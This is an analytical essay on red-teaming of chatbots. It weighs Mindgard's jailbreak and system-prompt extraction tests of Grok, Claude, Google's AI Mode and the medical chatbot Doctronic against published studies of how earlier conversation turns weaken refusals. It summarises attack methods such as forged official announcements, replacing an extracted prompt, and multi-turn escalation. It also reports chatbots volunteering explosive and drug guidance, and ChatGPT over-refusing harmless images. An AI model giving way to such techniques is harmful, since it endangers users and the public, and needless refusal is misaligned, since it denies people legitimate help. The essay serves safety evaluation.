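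CCDH later ran a similar test on GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o. Quinn, a journalist at the technology news site DIGIT, reported that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful replies to 120 prompts, compared with 52 for GPT-4o, and was more likely to continue risky conversations. With so few prompts, a difference of 11 replies could easily be due to chance. In both tests, unlike in the Grok conversation, the researchers named the subject before the chatbot suggested anything. The tests support the idea that a chatbot will extend a dangerous conversation unasked, as Grok did when it offered a more powerful explosive, but they provide little evidence about whether a chatbot would raise the subject first.

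Finally, a conversation about a chatbot's limits may bring prohibited topics into the text. A chatbot that explains what it refuses to do will probably mention weapons or drugs, and it then generates its next reply from a transcript containing those words. The Claude conversation fits this pattern, because Claude proposed malicious code and weapons while discussing which of its restrictions were real. The Grok conversation fits less well, because the system prompt Mindgard printed contains nothing about drugs or explosives. Grok must have drawn those subjects from its training or from parts of the conversation that Mindgard did not publish. This explanation is conjecture for both chatbots. A tester could check it by giving the same invitation after a discussion of limits and after an equally long discussion of something else.

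### A separate category or a slow jailbreak

Mindgard presents soft elicitation as an alternative to jailbreaking, and writes that its gentle question to Grok avoided the kinds of prompt people associate with jailbreak attempts. Yet the same post claims that Grok "jailbroke itself", and Mindgard's post on Claude describes jailbreaking a model first and then letting it drift towards worse material. The two terms are compatible if soft elicitation is the method and "jailbroken" is the model's resulting state. Mindgard does not make this distinction consistently, so it is hard to tell whether it claims to have found a new kind of attack or a new consequence of a familiar one.

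Other writers also use the word "jailbreak" inconsistently. Lennart Meincke, the lead author of the 2026 persuasion study, told Knowledge at Wharton that people can jailbreak models with basic persuasion, but the study's summary uses the word for technical exploits, which it contrasts with persuasion. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) applies the word to a simple prompt that, according to Mindgard, never explicitly requested sexual or violent content. By that usage, a prompt can be a jailbreak without naming the prohibited content.

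The broad meaning of "jailbreak" is more useful here. Mindgard's tester designed the invitation to Grok to get content the model was supposed to refuse, which is enough to make it a jailbreak. Soft elicitation is therefore a type of jailbreak whenever the user is seeking prohibited content, however gently. Volunteering is different because it describes the chatbot's behavior rather than the user's intent. A chatbot could in principle volunteer dangerous guidance to someone who didn't want it, although this didn't happen in any of Mindgard's conversations.

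There are still practical reasons to treat soft elicitation separately within the broader category. Researchers commonly test jailbreaks against a fixed list of prohibited requests. In *Before the Script, Set the Stage*, for example, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 80 such requests and counted an attack as successful only when the reply fully complied with the request. They recommend monitoring how a dialogue develops as well as its harmful content, but a test scored this way doesn't count dangerous output that no request on the list asked for. A developer could therefore do well on such tests without learning whether its chatbot volunteers dangerous guidance.

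The word "jailbreak" also implies that the model would otherwise have refused. *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* rejects the term for the early version of Grok 4 because it answered almost direct requests: "There is no jail to break out of." If Grok would still have explained how to make an explosive to anyone who asked in February 2026, Mindgard's gentle approach did not bypass a safeguard, and the unusual part of its result would be that Grok chose the topic. If Grok would have refused, the conversation was a jailbreak that needed no prohibited request. Without a direct request for comparison, either is possible.

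## How earlier turns weaken later refusals

The persuasion experiments and Mindgard's "guardrail collapse" hypothesis both suggest that earlier turns can weaken a chatbot's later refusals. Several research groups have tested for this effect, some by continuing conversations for longer and others by editing the transcript, and their results support a weaker version of Mindgard's hypothesis.

### How a concession stays in the conversation

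Suppose the kitchen goods shop's chatbot tells a customer that it can't discuss the new kettle, but that it will be worth the wait. The customer asks whether it is quieter than the old one, and the chatbot says yes. When the customer then asks about the price, the model reads a transcript in which the assistant has already talked about the new kettle twice. The rule against doing so is still at the top, but the assistant's latest replies go against it. A model trained to continue text tends to write what fits those replies, so a refusal becomes less likely. If it does give the price, that adds another example and makes it even less likely to refuse the next question.

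After a concession, a model can also build its next answer on what it has already written, as it does in harmless tasks. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) examined models that received a task in pieces and made several attempts at it. Their correct programs were on average 27% longer than those written from complete instructions in a single turn. The paper links the extra length to assumptions the models made before they had all the instructions.

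Researchers describe a reply's dependence on earlier turns with a short formula. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write it as:

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

Here qₜ is the user's message at turn t, rₜ is the reply, M is the model, and Hₜ₋₁ is the history of all messages and replies before that turn. The vertical bar means "given". Adding the pair (qₜ, rₜ) to Hₜ₋₁ gives Hₜ, the history for the next turn. The formula leaves out the system prompt.

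Carry-over is how much the history H changes the chance that the model refuses question q, compared with asking q in a new conversation. If the history makes a refusal less likely, earlier turns have weakened it, but a history can also make a refusal more likely. Carry-over is hard to measure in an ordinary conversation because the question changes along with the history.

### Safe replies over a long conversation

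The most direct test is to continue a conversation and count how many replies stay safe. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, did this with three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each conversation began with a harmful request, either for specialised medical advice that should come from a professional or about building weapons. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

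Salmani and Lewis measure conversation length by depth, which counts messages from both speakers. The opening request is depth 0, the model's first reply is depth 1, and the user's next message is depth 2. Depth 11 is the model's sixth reply, and depth 101 is its 51st.

| Model | Request | Safe replies at depth 1 | At depth 11 | At depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
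| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The figures for depth 11 come from an exhaustive search, in which every reply and every follow-up branched in two, giving 2,048 paths for each of ten runs. For depth 101, the researchers followed 2,500 separate conversations for each model and request. The results of the two experiments agreed where they overlapped.

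The share of safe replies fell by 39 to 57 percentage points between the first and sixth replies, but by only 16 to 23 over the next 45 replies. This looks like drift, but the average would also fall smoothly without any single conversation drifting if one conversation in ten switched from refusing to complying at each turn and then stayed that way.

Llama Guard generally rated the simulated user's messages as less harmful as the conversations went on, but the replies got worse. If each reply depended only on the latest message, the replies should have become safer too. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the conversation history affects the replies, but they acknowledge that a message can look harmless and still pursue the original request indirectly.

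The study has other weaknesses. It relied on one automated judge, which may have labelled some late replies unsafe because of the hostile conversation around them. The researchers mention an initial check that scored replies without that context, but give no figures. Each model played both parts, so each faced a different adversary. A human might have given up, changed the subject or found a better approach. Two requests are too few to estimate how common the decline is. Most importantly, the number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's own earlier replies all grew together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

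### Changing the history but not the question

In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of conversation history. They started with conversations that led a model to comply with a harmful request, then edited the earlier turns and left the last question unchanged.

Reordering the earlier turns substantially reduced compliance, although their content was the same. Shortening the history also reduced compliance, but keeping the last two parts of the conversation reduced it more than keeping only the last one, so a longer history did not always weaken the refusal more. Reordering may have reduced compliance because the scrambled conversation made less sense and the final question no longer followed from it. Still, the question was identical in every version, so its wording cannot explain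 the differences.

Li and colleagues also inserted a refusal into the conversation history. This reduced later compliance wherever they put it, most strongly when it came late in the conversation or replaced the opening. The model seems to stay consistent with an earlier refusal, much as it does with an earlier concession, so a firm refusal may protect later turns as well as the current one.

In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, the researchers removed the conversation history, so the model received each message as if it were the first. The share of harmful requests that eventually got a full answer fell from 94% to roughly 70%. Removing any of the other components made less difference. The requests that still succeeded did so through the wording of individual messages and repeated attempts, without any carry-over from earlier turns.

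The study's main experiments tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 3, which were already old when the paper appeared. Failure rates ranged from 74% for Claude to 96.1% for Gemini. These rates are a poor guide to how often a current chatbot would fail, because they come from a purpose-built series of attacks on models that developers have since replaced. The effect of editing the conversation history is more likely to have lasted, because newer chatbots still generate each reply from the whole transcript.

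A refusal can also carry over to harmless requests. In *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) opened 30 conversations with GPT-5.1 on the ChatGPT website by uploading a copyrighted photograph and asking ChatGPT to remove the watermark. ChatGPT rightly refused, but it then refused 116 of 120 requests for harmless, unrelated images, such as a coffee cup on a table. In ten control conversations without the photograph or the refusal, it produced all 40 requested images. It wrote a short computer program every time it was asked, so the refusals were confined to images.

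This is over-refusal (declining a harmless request) that carries over from one turn to the next. It may not come from the model continuing its own text, because the website could have marked the whole conversation as a copyright risk, or a separate filter could have read the earlier turns along with each new request. ChatGPT's replies attributed the refusals to the earlier requests in 13 of the 30 conversations, but a chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence. One person ran the study on one website, and some of its counts differ slightly between passages. These discrepancies are too small to explain the gap between 116 of 120 and none of 40, but the controls lacked both the photograph and the refusal, so either could have caused the gap.

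### A sharp change inside one model

Li and colleagues also measured how strongly the activations in Llama 3 8B's final layer matched a "refusal direction" during these conversations. Earlier research had found this direction, a pattern in a model's internal activations that is strong when the model is about to refuse. Suppressing it stops the model from refusing.

The value was 2.35 when the model received the harmful request directly. It was 0.13 after the first turn of the constructed conversation, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. About 94% of the fall came with the first turn, although the paper describes a steady drift away from refusal. A map of the model's internal states showed a similar pattern, with one large jump followed by small steps. The numbers are better evidence than the map, because such maps reduce thousands of dimensions to two and can distort distances.

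In Li and colleagues' account, the opening of a conversation can move the model most of the way to compliance, and its own replies then keep it there. They conclude that a refusal can fail without first weakening gradually. Salmani and Lewis report no change this sudden.

The low value may only mean that the model did not classify the opening message of the constructed conversation as something to refuse, since that message was milder than the direct request. The paper also reports low values for harmless technical discussions and fiction. A weak refusal signal therefore does not prove that a safeguard has failed, because the message may have contained nothing to trigger it.

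### What follows a first failure

Mindgard's hypothesis is about what happens to other restrictions after one has failed. Yang, Xiao and colleagues tested this fairly directly in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025). They used four known jailbreak methods to attack 15 models with 320 harmful requests, then asked further, undisguised harmful questions in the same conversation.

When the first attack succeeded and the next question was about the same subject, the models gave a harmful answer 53% to 65% of the time on average, depending on the method. When the next question was about something else, the average was 20% to 29%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers asked the unrelated questions whether or not the first attack had worked. Some related questions, such as a request to expand on one step of a plan, were also easy to answer from the text already in the conversation.

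The averages also combine models that behaved very differently. Claude 3 Sonnet, the only commercial model in the test, answered 10% to 18% of the related questions and at most 11% of the unrelated ones. Zephyr, a small open-weight model, answered about two thirds or more of both kinds. It may have answered many of them even without the earlier turns, but Yang and colleagues do not report how often each model answered the same questions in a new conversation. Without that figure, we cannot tell how much of the later harm resulted from the earlier turns.

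One of their results looks like a collapse in refusals. Two Llama 2 models answered fewer than 4% of the unrelated second questions, but once they had answered one, they went on to answer 67% to 80% of the questions in the third, fourth and fifth turns. The second harmful answer may have made the models more likely to answer later questions. Alternatively, the few conversations that got that far may have begun with unusually effective attacks, which stayed in the transcript and kept working.

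The same difficulty affects a more recent study of ordinary chatbot behaviour. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined whether chatbots break rules of social conduct, for example by flattering users or claiming to have feelings. They continued 270 conversations for three more exchanges, with another model playing the user. Chatbots broke a particular rule in these later exchanges in 82.4% of cases where their first reply had broken it, and in 45.9% of cases where their first reply had followed it, so a later violation was about 1.8 times as likely after an initial one.

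That is a prediction and doesn't establish a cause. A lonely user's message may prompt flattery in every reply, whatever the chatbot wrote first. To separate the effect of the message from that of the first reply, the researchers would have had to replace the first reply with one that had no violation and continue from there, as Li and colleagues did with refusals. Among the cases that began with a violation, the rate also didn't climb, staying between 67% and 69% in each of the next three replies. And flattery is very different from instructions for making an explosive, which developers train their models much harder to refuse.

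### More turns also mean more tries

Like rerolls, extra turns give the user more chances to succeed, even if no turn affects any other. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, the chance of at least one success in 25 tries is 72%. Mindgard's conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about 25 turns.

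Published comparisons often don't rule out the possibility that multi-turn attacks succeed more often because they get more tries. *AutoAdv* (2025), which describes an automated attack, reports a success rate of 86% over five turns and 35% in one, and suggests that long exchanges weaken a model's defences. But five independent tries at 35% would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Repeated tries are rarely independent, because a model that firmly refuses a request will probably refuse it again. Five separate attempts would therefore succeed somewhat less than 88% of the time, but the comparison cannot show whether the rate would be below 86%.

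Replies in the conduct study were far from independent. If each of three further replies had independently had about a 68% chance of containing a violation, 97% of the cases that began with a violation would have included at least one more. The actual figure was 82%, because the further violations clustered in some conversations and were absent from others.

Yang and colleagues report that unrelated follow-up questions added 9 to 12 percentage points to the share of harmful requests that the models answered, but this gain also includes the effect of retries. Each request came up about ten times as a follow-up, in different conversations, and one harmful answer was enough to count the request as answered. When the researchers increased the number of follow-ups from 10 to 200 for two of the models, the gain almost doubled, as one would expect from giving each request more chances.

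One way to avoid the problem is to judge only the last reply. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) does this because counting success at any of N turns amounts to giving a single-message attacker N attempts. However, this method misses harmful replies that came earlier. Another solution is to give every attack the same number of turns and retries. When Zhang and colleagues did this for five published attacks, some lost much of their advantage and the ranking changed. They also found that repeatedly sampling from one fixed strategy could do about as well as more elaborate ways of varying the approach.

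*MultiBreak* (2026) gave each approach one attempt, and conversations still exposed more failures than single messages did, so retries do not explain the whole difference. However, a different method wrote the single messages, so their quality may have differed. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that the same content could get a different result depending on how the attacker structured it. Protection against single-message attacks did not guarantee protection against attacks over several turns, or the reverse.

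Retries also do not easily explain the decline that Salmani and Lewis measured. They counted the share of safe replies at each depth and let every conversation continue after an unsafe reply. If each try were independent, that share would have stayed level, because the 51st try would be no more likely to succeed than the first. Something about the conversation must have changed, whether the model's earlier replies or the way the simulated user phrased its messages.

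Where carry-over occurs, it may depend heavily on the kind of attack. *APort Vault* (2026) tested AI agents that authorise payments and compared single-message attacks with attacks over several turns. Attacks using forged records succeeded in 1 of 2,184 single-message attempts and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts. For the other kinds of attack, the extra turns made almost no difference, and emotional manipulation failed in all of its roughly 2,300 attempts in either format. Payments are a narrow domain, and the test recorded whether the money moved, not whether the model refused. Still, the results show that a single technique can produce a large average effect of long conversations.

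### Drift, collapse or retries in Mindgard's conversations

The three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Chance of a refusal as the conversation goes on | If a tester removes the earlier turns | Refusals on unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries | Stays the same at every turn | No change | No change |
| Gradual drift | Falls a little at a time | Refusals recover, the more so the more turns are gone | May weaken slowly |
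| Sudden collapse | Drops sharply after one breach and stays low | Refusals recover once the breach is gone | Weaken sharply as well |

Mindgard's conversation with Claude fits gradual drift best, because the answers became more detailed several times before the explosive appeared. Repeated attempts are a serious alternative explanation, and a single run cannot distinguish between the two. The tester used some of the 25 turns to ask about banned words, but even ten real attempts to get dangerous content, each with a 5% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 40% of the time.

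The Grok conversation was much shorter, so there was less opportunity for drift or for an attempt to succeed by chance. If earlier turns weakened Grok's refusal, they must have done so quickly, as the first turn did in the measurements on Llama 3 8B. But without a control conversation, it is unclear whether Grok would have refused in the first place.

Mindgard's account also contains evidence against a general collapse of Grok's safeguards. The output filter that stopped Grok's first attempt to write something dangerous still worked after Grok disclosed its system prompt. Earlier turns affect a chatbot because it reads and continues them, so they can affect a separate classifier only if it reads them too.

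Studies of chatbots provide good evidence that a harmful or permissive turn can make the next refusal less likely, especially on the same subject, and that a clear refusal can make it more likely. They don't support the idea that one breach disables every other restriction. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, on average most unrelated questions still failed to get past the restrictions, even with older models that had weak safeguards. In most of the studies' experiments, the turn that weakened later refusals was a harmful answer or part of an attack. None tested the disclosure of a system prompt, which was Grok's first supposed breach.

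## Whether exposing the system prompt weakens refusals

### How often system prompts become known

A persistent user can get most models to reveal something from their system prompt. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tested 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. They placed a random 16-character code in each model's system prompt and told the model never to reveal it. An AI agent, guided by a human researcher, then tried to get each model to reveal the code. It succeeded with 296 of them (82%). Another 50 were still pending when the researchers wrote up their results, and they had discarded the remaining 17. The earlier studies they list covered between two and ten models each.

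A model counted as leaking if it revealed the code even once, in any number of attempts. The 82% is therefore the share of models that leaked at least once, and is little guide to the odds of a leak in any one conversation. Each of these models put a user's request above an explicit order in its system prompt at least once. Serpa and colleagues add that a model that leaks the code would not necessarily also give harmful content. Grok's disclosure to Mindgard was a milder lapse, if it was one at all, because Grok's prompt allowed it to share its guidelines with users who asked.

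Finished products also leak their system prompts. Serpa and colleagues report that Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025) tested 14,904 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions, and found 92.2% vulnerable to extraction. A 2024 study reportedly raised the average success rate of extraction from 17.7% to 86.2% by continuing the conversation over several turns. Developers have since replaced the models of that period, so the increase is mainly of historical interest.

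*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a test by the security firm Quarkslab of a customer's support assistant. The testers made more than two hundred attempts, and the assistant never revealed its system prompt. The first 129 attempts, which all asked the assistant about itself in some way, produced nothing. An indirect technique then exposed much of what surrounded the prompt, including the names of the assistant's components, the searches it ran, internal documents written for support staff and the output of its safety classifier.

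xAI and Anthropic, by contrast, publish many of their prompts themselves. Anthropic's practice, as Willison noted, started with models from the Claude 3 family. In November 2025 Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their most advanced systems. That does not make those prompts secret, because strangers extract and share them. According to Serpa and colleagues, public collections cover more than 30 AI products.

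### Four explanations for a refusal that fails after exposure

Suppose the kitchen goods shop's chatbot recites its instruction not to discuss the new kettle before November, and a few messages later tells the customer the price. There are at least four ways this could happen, and in two of them reciting the instruction does not contribute to the disclosure.

The customer may have learned something useful from the instructions, such as the launch month, and used it to ask a better question. Or reciting the instructions may have changed the chatbot's later replies, because the model was now continuing a conversation in which the assistant shares things the shop wanted to keep private. The customer's manner may also have already made the chatbot more likely to disclose private information, so that it would have given the price even if the instructions had never come up. Finally, the chatbot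 may tell the price to anyone who asks.

| Explanation | What weakens the refusal | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The user reads the rules and adapts to them | A user who has read a published prompt does just as well in a new conversation that never mentions it |
| Transcript | The disclosure becomes part of the text the model continues | Refusals weaken even if the user's later messages make no use of the prompt, and recover when a tester deletes the disclosure |
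| Pliable conversation | The user's approach, which also produced the disclosure | The same approach works when the prompt never comes out |
| Weak refusals | Nothing; the model had no firm refusal to lose | A direct request in a new conversation gets the same content |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same conversation. A model with weak refusals may become weaker still after a disclosure, and a user who has read the rules may also be a skilled flatterer. Hiding the prompt would help if the cause is the user's knowledge of the rules or the disclosure's presence in the transcript. It would not help if the model gives way under conversational pressure or its refusals are already weak, because those problems call for changes to the model or its filters.

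### What a reader of the prompt can learn

Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* (March 2026) makes the fullest case for the knowledge explanation. Doctronic is a medical chatbot that renews prescriptions in a pilot scheme in Utah. The tester extracted about sixty pages of instructions, made up of one prompt for a coordinator that directs patients and eight for the specialists it can call on. The tester then gave Doctronic forged official announcements, which it accepted as updates to its guidance. After that, it repeated a conspiracy theory about vaccines, recommended three times the standard dose of an opioid painkiller in a note for a doctor, and gave a 25-step method for making an illegal drug.

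According to Mindgard, an attacker can learn from a system prompt which tools a chatbot can use, where its rules contradict each other and what went wrong in the developer's own tests. Mindgard treats a prohibition in capital letters as a sign that the model has already done what it prohibits and might do it again.

Willison (2025) described in July how xAI edited Grok's published prompt to correct embarrassing answers. xAI added instructions not to rely on the web or posts on X when a user asked about Grok's identity or preferences. Anyone who read the edit learned what Grok had been doing wrong and could check whether the new rule worked.

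The Doctronic test is weaker evidence than the argument it accompanies. The forged announcements drew on a detail in the prompt about the model's knowledge, but they worked mainly because they looked official, and a tester could have invented them without reading the prompt's sixty pages of instructions. Mindgard did not test the forgeries without first extracting the prompt. It also acknowledges that it could not judge whether the drug instructions were accurate.

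One of Mindgard's more serious findings is a different weakness, which is that a user can add text to Doctronic's system prompt. Doctronic stores the notes it writes for doctors and adds them to the system prompt in later conversations, so the inflated dose came back in a new chat as if it were part of the patient's history. Keeping the system prompt confidential would not prevent this.

A 2023 study relevant to the knowledge explanation reportedly extracted the system prompt of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, and used the text to search for jailbreaks. The result supports that explanation if the same search does worse without the text, but not if the prompt was just a convenient starting point and the search does about as well without it.

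How much an attacker can learn from a leaked system prompt depends on what it contains. The low share of leaked applications with rules against jailbreaks suggests that most prompts contain little about defending the model. The text Mindgard published from Grok had no rules about drugs or explosives that a tester could have studied for weaknesses. Nayan and colleagues say that leakage can weaken safety controls and help with targeted attacks, which may well be right for a prompt full of specific safety rules. Their experiments measure how well a detector can stop the extraction, so they don't test this claim.

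### Whether the disclosure changes later replies

Studies of carry-over make the transcript explanation credible, although they did not test system prompt disclosures. Unlike a harmful answer, a recited system prompt usually contains nothing dangerous for the model to expand on. If reciting it weakens refusals, it must do so by showing the model an assistant that breaks its rules, so the effect should be smaller when sharing the prompt breaks no rule.

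Reciting the system prompt could even strengthen refusals. If the prompt includes safety rules, reciting them puts a fresh copy near the end of the conversation. Anthropic does something similar on purpose when it appends a reminder to a user's message. xAI found that Grok 4 refused more harmful requests when it reasoned explicitly over its refusal policy, and reciting that policy might prompt the same kind of reasoning. This is speculation, but no more so than the claim that reciting the prompt weakens refusals.

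The text Grok recited to Mindgard would not have had this benefit, because it lacked the refusal policy. It did include a line that placed no restrictions on adult or offensive content beyond those stated elsewhere. Repeating that line late in the conversation might have made Grok's replies slightly more permissive, but the line does not mention crime or weapons, and it already appears at the start of every conversation.

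Mindgard states the transcript explanation most directly in *Feeling Lucky, or Liable?*, a post of 9 February 2026 about AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine. Mindgard writes that merely obtaining the system prompt "materially weakens a model's defenses", and that a model sets itself a precedent when it breaks its rule against revealing the prompt. The post appeared two days before Mindgard began the Grok audit, so Mindgard already had this theory when it saw Grok's replies, and the theory may have influenced how it interpreted them.

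Unlike the Grok test, the AI Mode test had a baseline, in which the chatbot refused a direct request for erotic writing. The tester then extracted its system prompt, had the chatbot help draft a more permissive version, and told it to treat that version as active for the session. The chatbot then wrote what it had refused. Mindgard calls the change clear and repeatable, but gives no counts.

Between the first refusal and the erotic writing, the tester changed at least two things, the disclosure and the rewritten instructions. The order of events suggests that the rewritten instructions mattered more. When the tester asked for a permissive version of the prompt straight after the disclosure, which is when Mindgard's theory predicts weakness, AI Mode refused and cited safety concerns. It agreed only after the tester reassured it that the exercise was hypothetical. The disclosure may have made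 it easier to persuade, but the post gives no evidence that it did.

Another difficulty is that the extracted text, which Mindgard prints in full, has no rule about adult content, so the tester can't have found a loophole in one. The text deals with links, tone, brevity and image searches. It also has no instruction to keep its contents confidential, so if AI Mode broke a rule by reciting them, that rule must have come from its training or from text that Mindgard did not recover.

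Doctronic is a better candidate, since its prompt emphatically forbade disclosure. Mindgard reports that a chatbot becomes "much more biddable" after reciting its prompt. The tester already had a copy of Doctronic's prompt but still started each new attack by getting it to recite the prompt again, which hints that the recital was useful for something other than information. But the deception that produced the recital also prepared Doctronic to accept the forged announcements, so the deception alone may have been enough.

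### Pliable conversations and weak refusals

A user who can charm or trick a chatbot into revealing its system prompt can probably get it to do other things it shouldn't. If so, disclosures and dangerous replies will tend to occur in the same conversations even when neither causes the other. This can make it look as if exposing the prompt weakens refusals when it doesn't.

In a hypothetical set of 200 conversations, half involve a user whose approach makes the chatbot more compliant. In those 100, the chatbot discloses its system prompt 80 times, and it gives dangerous guidance at the same rate, one in five, whether or not it has disclosed the prompt. In the other 100, it discloses the prompt ten times and never gives dangerous guidance.

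- With a disclosure: 16 of 90 conversations include dangerous guidance, or 18%.
- Without a disclosure: 4 of 110 do, or 4%.

In this example, dangerous guidance is about five times as common after a disclosure, even though the disclosure has no effect. A tester who saw only these totals could easily conclude that extracting the system prompt weakens the chatbot's refusals. Mindgard says it has "repeatedly found" extraction to be a reliable precursor to wider failures, but extraction could precede those failures without causing them.

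Snapchat's My AI is the closest thing to a real test of this explanation because it gave prohibited replies both with and without system prompt extraction. Mindgard calls the longer method, with extraction, overkill. This suggests that disclosure was not necessary, at least for My AI, but doesn't show whether it helped.

However, a pliable chatbot may not give way on everything. In El Yadini's account, the assistant disclosed documents and classifier output but not its system prompt. Serpa and colleagues point out that a model can reveal a secret in response to a request that looks harmless. Pliability is most convincing as an explanation when the user's approach would plausibly both expose the system prompt and weaken refusals, as sustained flattery or a false claim of authority might.

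The best evidence for the weak refusals explanation comes from Grok. In July 2025, within two days of Grok 4's release, a forum user asked it for several kinds of dangerous material. The user used no role play, gradual escalation or other known techniques, and added at most a token excuse. Grok answered requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, an illegal drug, terrorist propaganda and suicide. It sometimes answered even after describing a request as dangerous and illegal in its visible reasoning. Within days xAI added simple keyword filters for some of these subjects, but the user reported that the same methods still worked.

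The user gave no success rates and did not check whether the instructions would work. xAI had launched the model without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*), so it had no figures of its own to compare with the claim. Even so, the test shows that Grok 4 could fail to refuse plain requests before anyone had asked about its system prompt in that conversation.

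It is unclear whether this was still true in February 2026. Grok 4 refused almost everything in xAI's August 2025 test, but xAI presents it as an advantage that the model had become more precise and refused only requests with a clear intent to do harm. A plain question about how to make an explosive, with no stated purpose, may not show that intent. Grok might therefore have passed xAI's test and still have answered Mindgard's tester if the tester had simply asked.

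Grok's wording is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. It introduced its list of eight subjects as things it would normally deflect, refuse or bury in disclaimers, but the tester had just asked for things of that kind.

Weak refusals are a less convincing explanation for the other chatbots Mindgard tested. AI Mode refused the direct request at first, and Claude refused most of the violent scenarios in the CNN and CCDH test. The evidence for Doctronic is unclear, because Mindgard expected its safety measures to intervene but never describes asking for the drug instructions without the forgeries.

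Neither the extraction studies nor Mindgard's tests isolate the effect of disclosure. Serpa and colleagues stopped once a model revealed its code, without requesting harmful content. Mindgard requested harmful content but also changed the tone of the conversation, the instructions or the chatbot's supposed role. An experiment that changed one of these at a time could distinguish between the four explanations.

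### How far Grok's refusals depend on its prompt

If a model's refusals depend mainly on rules in its system prompt, anything that undermines those rules should weaken its refusals more. Grok 4 seems to be such a model, given how much xAI credits to the refusal policy in its prompt. xAI reports a similar effect on jailbreaks from adding a warning about them to the prompt. It relied on the policy to prevent help with hacking, and it lists the prompt as an extra layer of defence against help with radiological and nuclear weapons.

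The same approach was less successful when Grok acted as an agent, carrying out a series of actions such as running programs or sending emails. On a public set of malicious tasks for agents, Grok 4 complied 14% of the time, even without a jailbreak. xAI again gives no figure for Grok without the policy.

SplxAI tested the extreme case, in which the model has no system prompt, and reported that Grok 4 leaked restricted data and obeyed hostile instructions in over 99% of attempts. The company ran the attacks on its own testing platform and argues in the same post that every business using a language model needs regular testing of this kind.

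SplxAI removed the system prompt, whereas disclosure leaves it in place, so this result is not evidence about exposure. The policy works because the model processes it before answering, and the model still does so after a user has seen the policy.

Disclosure could still do harm indirectly, by helping a user argue with the rules or write a convincing replacement for them. Mindgard's test of AI Mode suggests that replacement is the more serious threat, and a user gains more from replacing the prompt when the model relies on it more. Because Grok depends on written rules, it is more important to prevent users from overriding them, but that does not mean the rules should be hidden. xAI apparently agreed, since it published Grok's consumer prompts while relying on prompt text for safety.

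### What published prompts can tell us

When a developer publishes a system prompt, users can learn what it says without the chatbot disclosing it in the conversation. This makes it possible to test the effect of users' knowledge separately from the effect of a disclosure in the transcript. If knowing the prompt were enough to weaken refusals much, attackers should do better against Claude and Grok, whose prompts are published, than against similar chatbots with unpublished prompts. They should also do better after a developer publishes a prompt than before, while people who have not read it should see no difference.

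The available comparisons do not show a strong effect. Claude's developer publishes its system prompts, and Claude was one of only two chatbots that mostly refused in the CNN and CCDH test. The companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI publish nothing comparable, and all three chatbots assisted in more than half of their replies. Grok's prompts are also public, and Grok 4 was easy to misuse at its release. Since the chatbots with published prompts include one of the strongest at refusing and one of the weakest, differences in training and filters must matter much more than publication does.

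The comparison supports no further conclusion. The CNN and CCDH researchers posed as teenagers, not as attackers who had studied the prompts, so their test could not have detected much of an advantage from reading them. The test also left out Grok. The unpublished group is contaminated because people have extracted and shared many of its prompts. A fair comparison would need a prompt that attackers could not obtain.

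Individual prompt edits might be more informative. Willison records that on 19 November 2025 Anthropic added a passage about respect and dignity to Claude Sonnet 4.5's prompt. The wording is similar to that which Mindgard blames for Claude's susceptibility to praise, and Mindgard's tester audited the model eleven weeks after the edit. Because the model predates the edit, someone could in principle compare how it responded to flattery before and after. A change would suggest that the passage itself had an effect. To show that knowing about the passage also matters, a tester would have to show that people who had read it had more success than people who had not.

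Grok 4 and Grok 4 Heavy can also be compared, because according to a report Willison relayed, Heavy did not reveal its system prompt and regular Grok 4 did. If disclosure makes a large difference, Heavy should refuse more consistently in long conversations. But Heavy also uses far more computing on each answer, which could affect its refusals whether or not its prompt is exposed.

### The dispute over secrecy

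OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, includes system prompt leakage in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. According to Serpa and colleagues, OWASP advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and to keep passwords, access keys and similar material out of it. Serpa and colleagues draw the same lesson from their own results and recommend enforcing critical rules outside the model, with checks that always give the same answer for the same input.

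Mindgard takes nearly the opposite view. It calls open system prompts "an invitation for models to be misused" and advises businesses to protect, test and monitor them like credentials. It complains that companies give low priority to reports of leaked prompts because they assume the text has little value.

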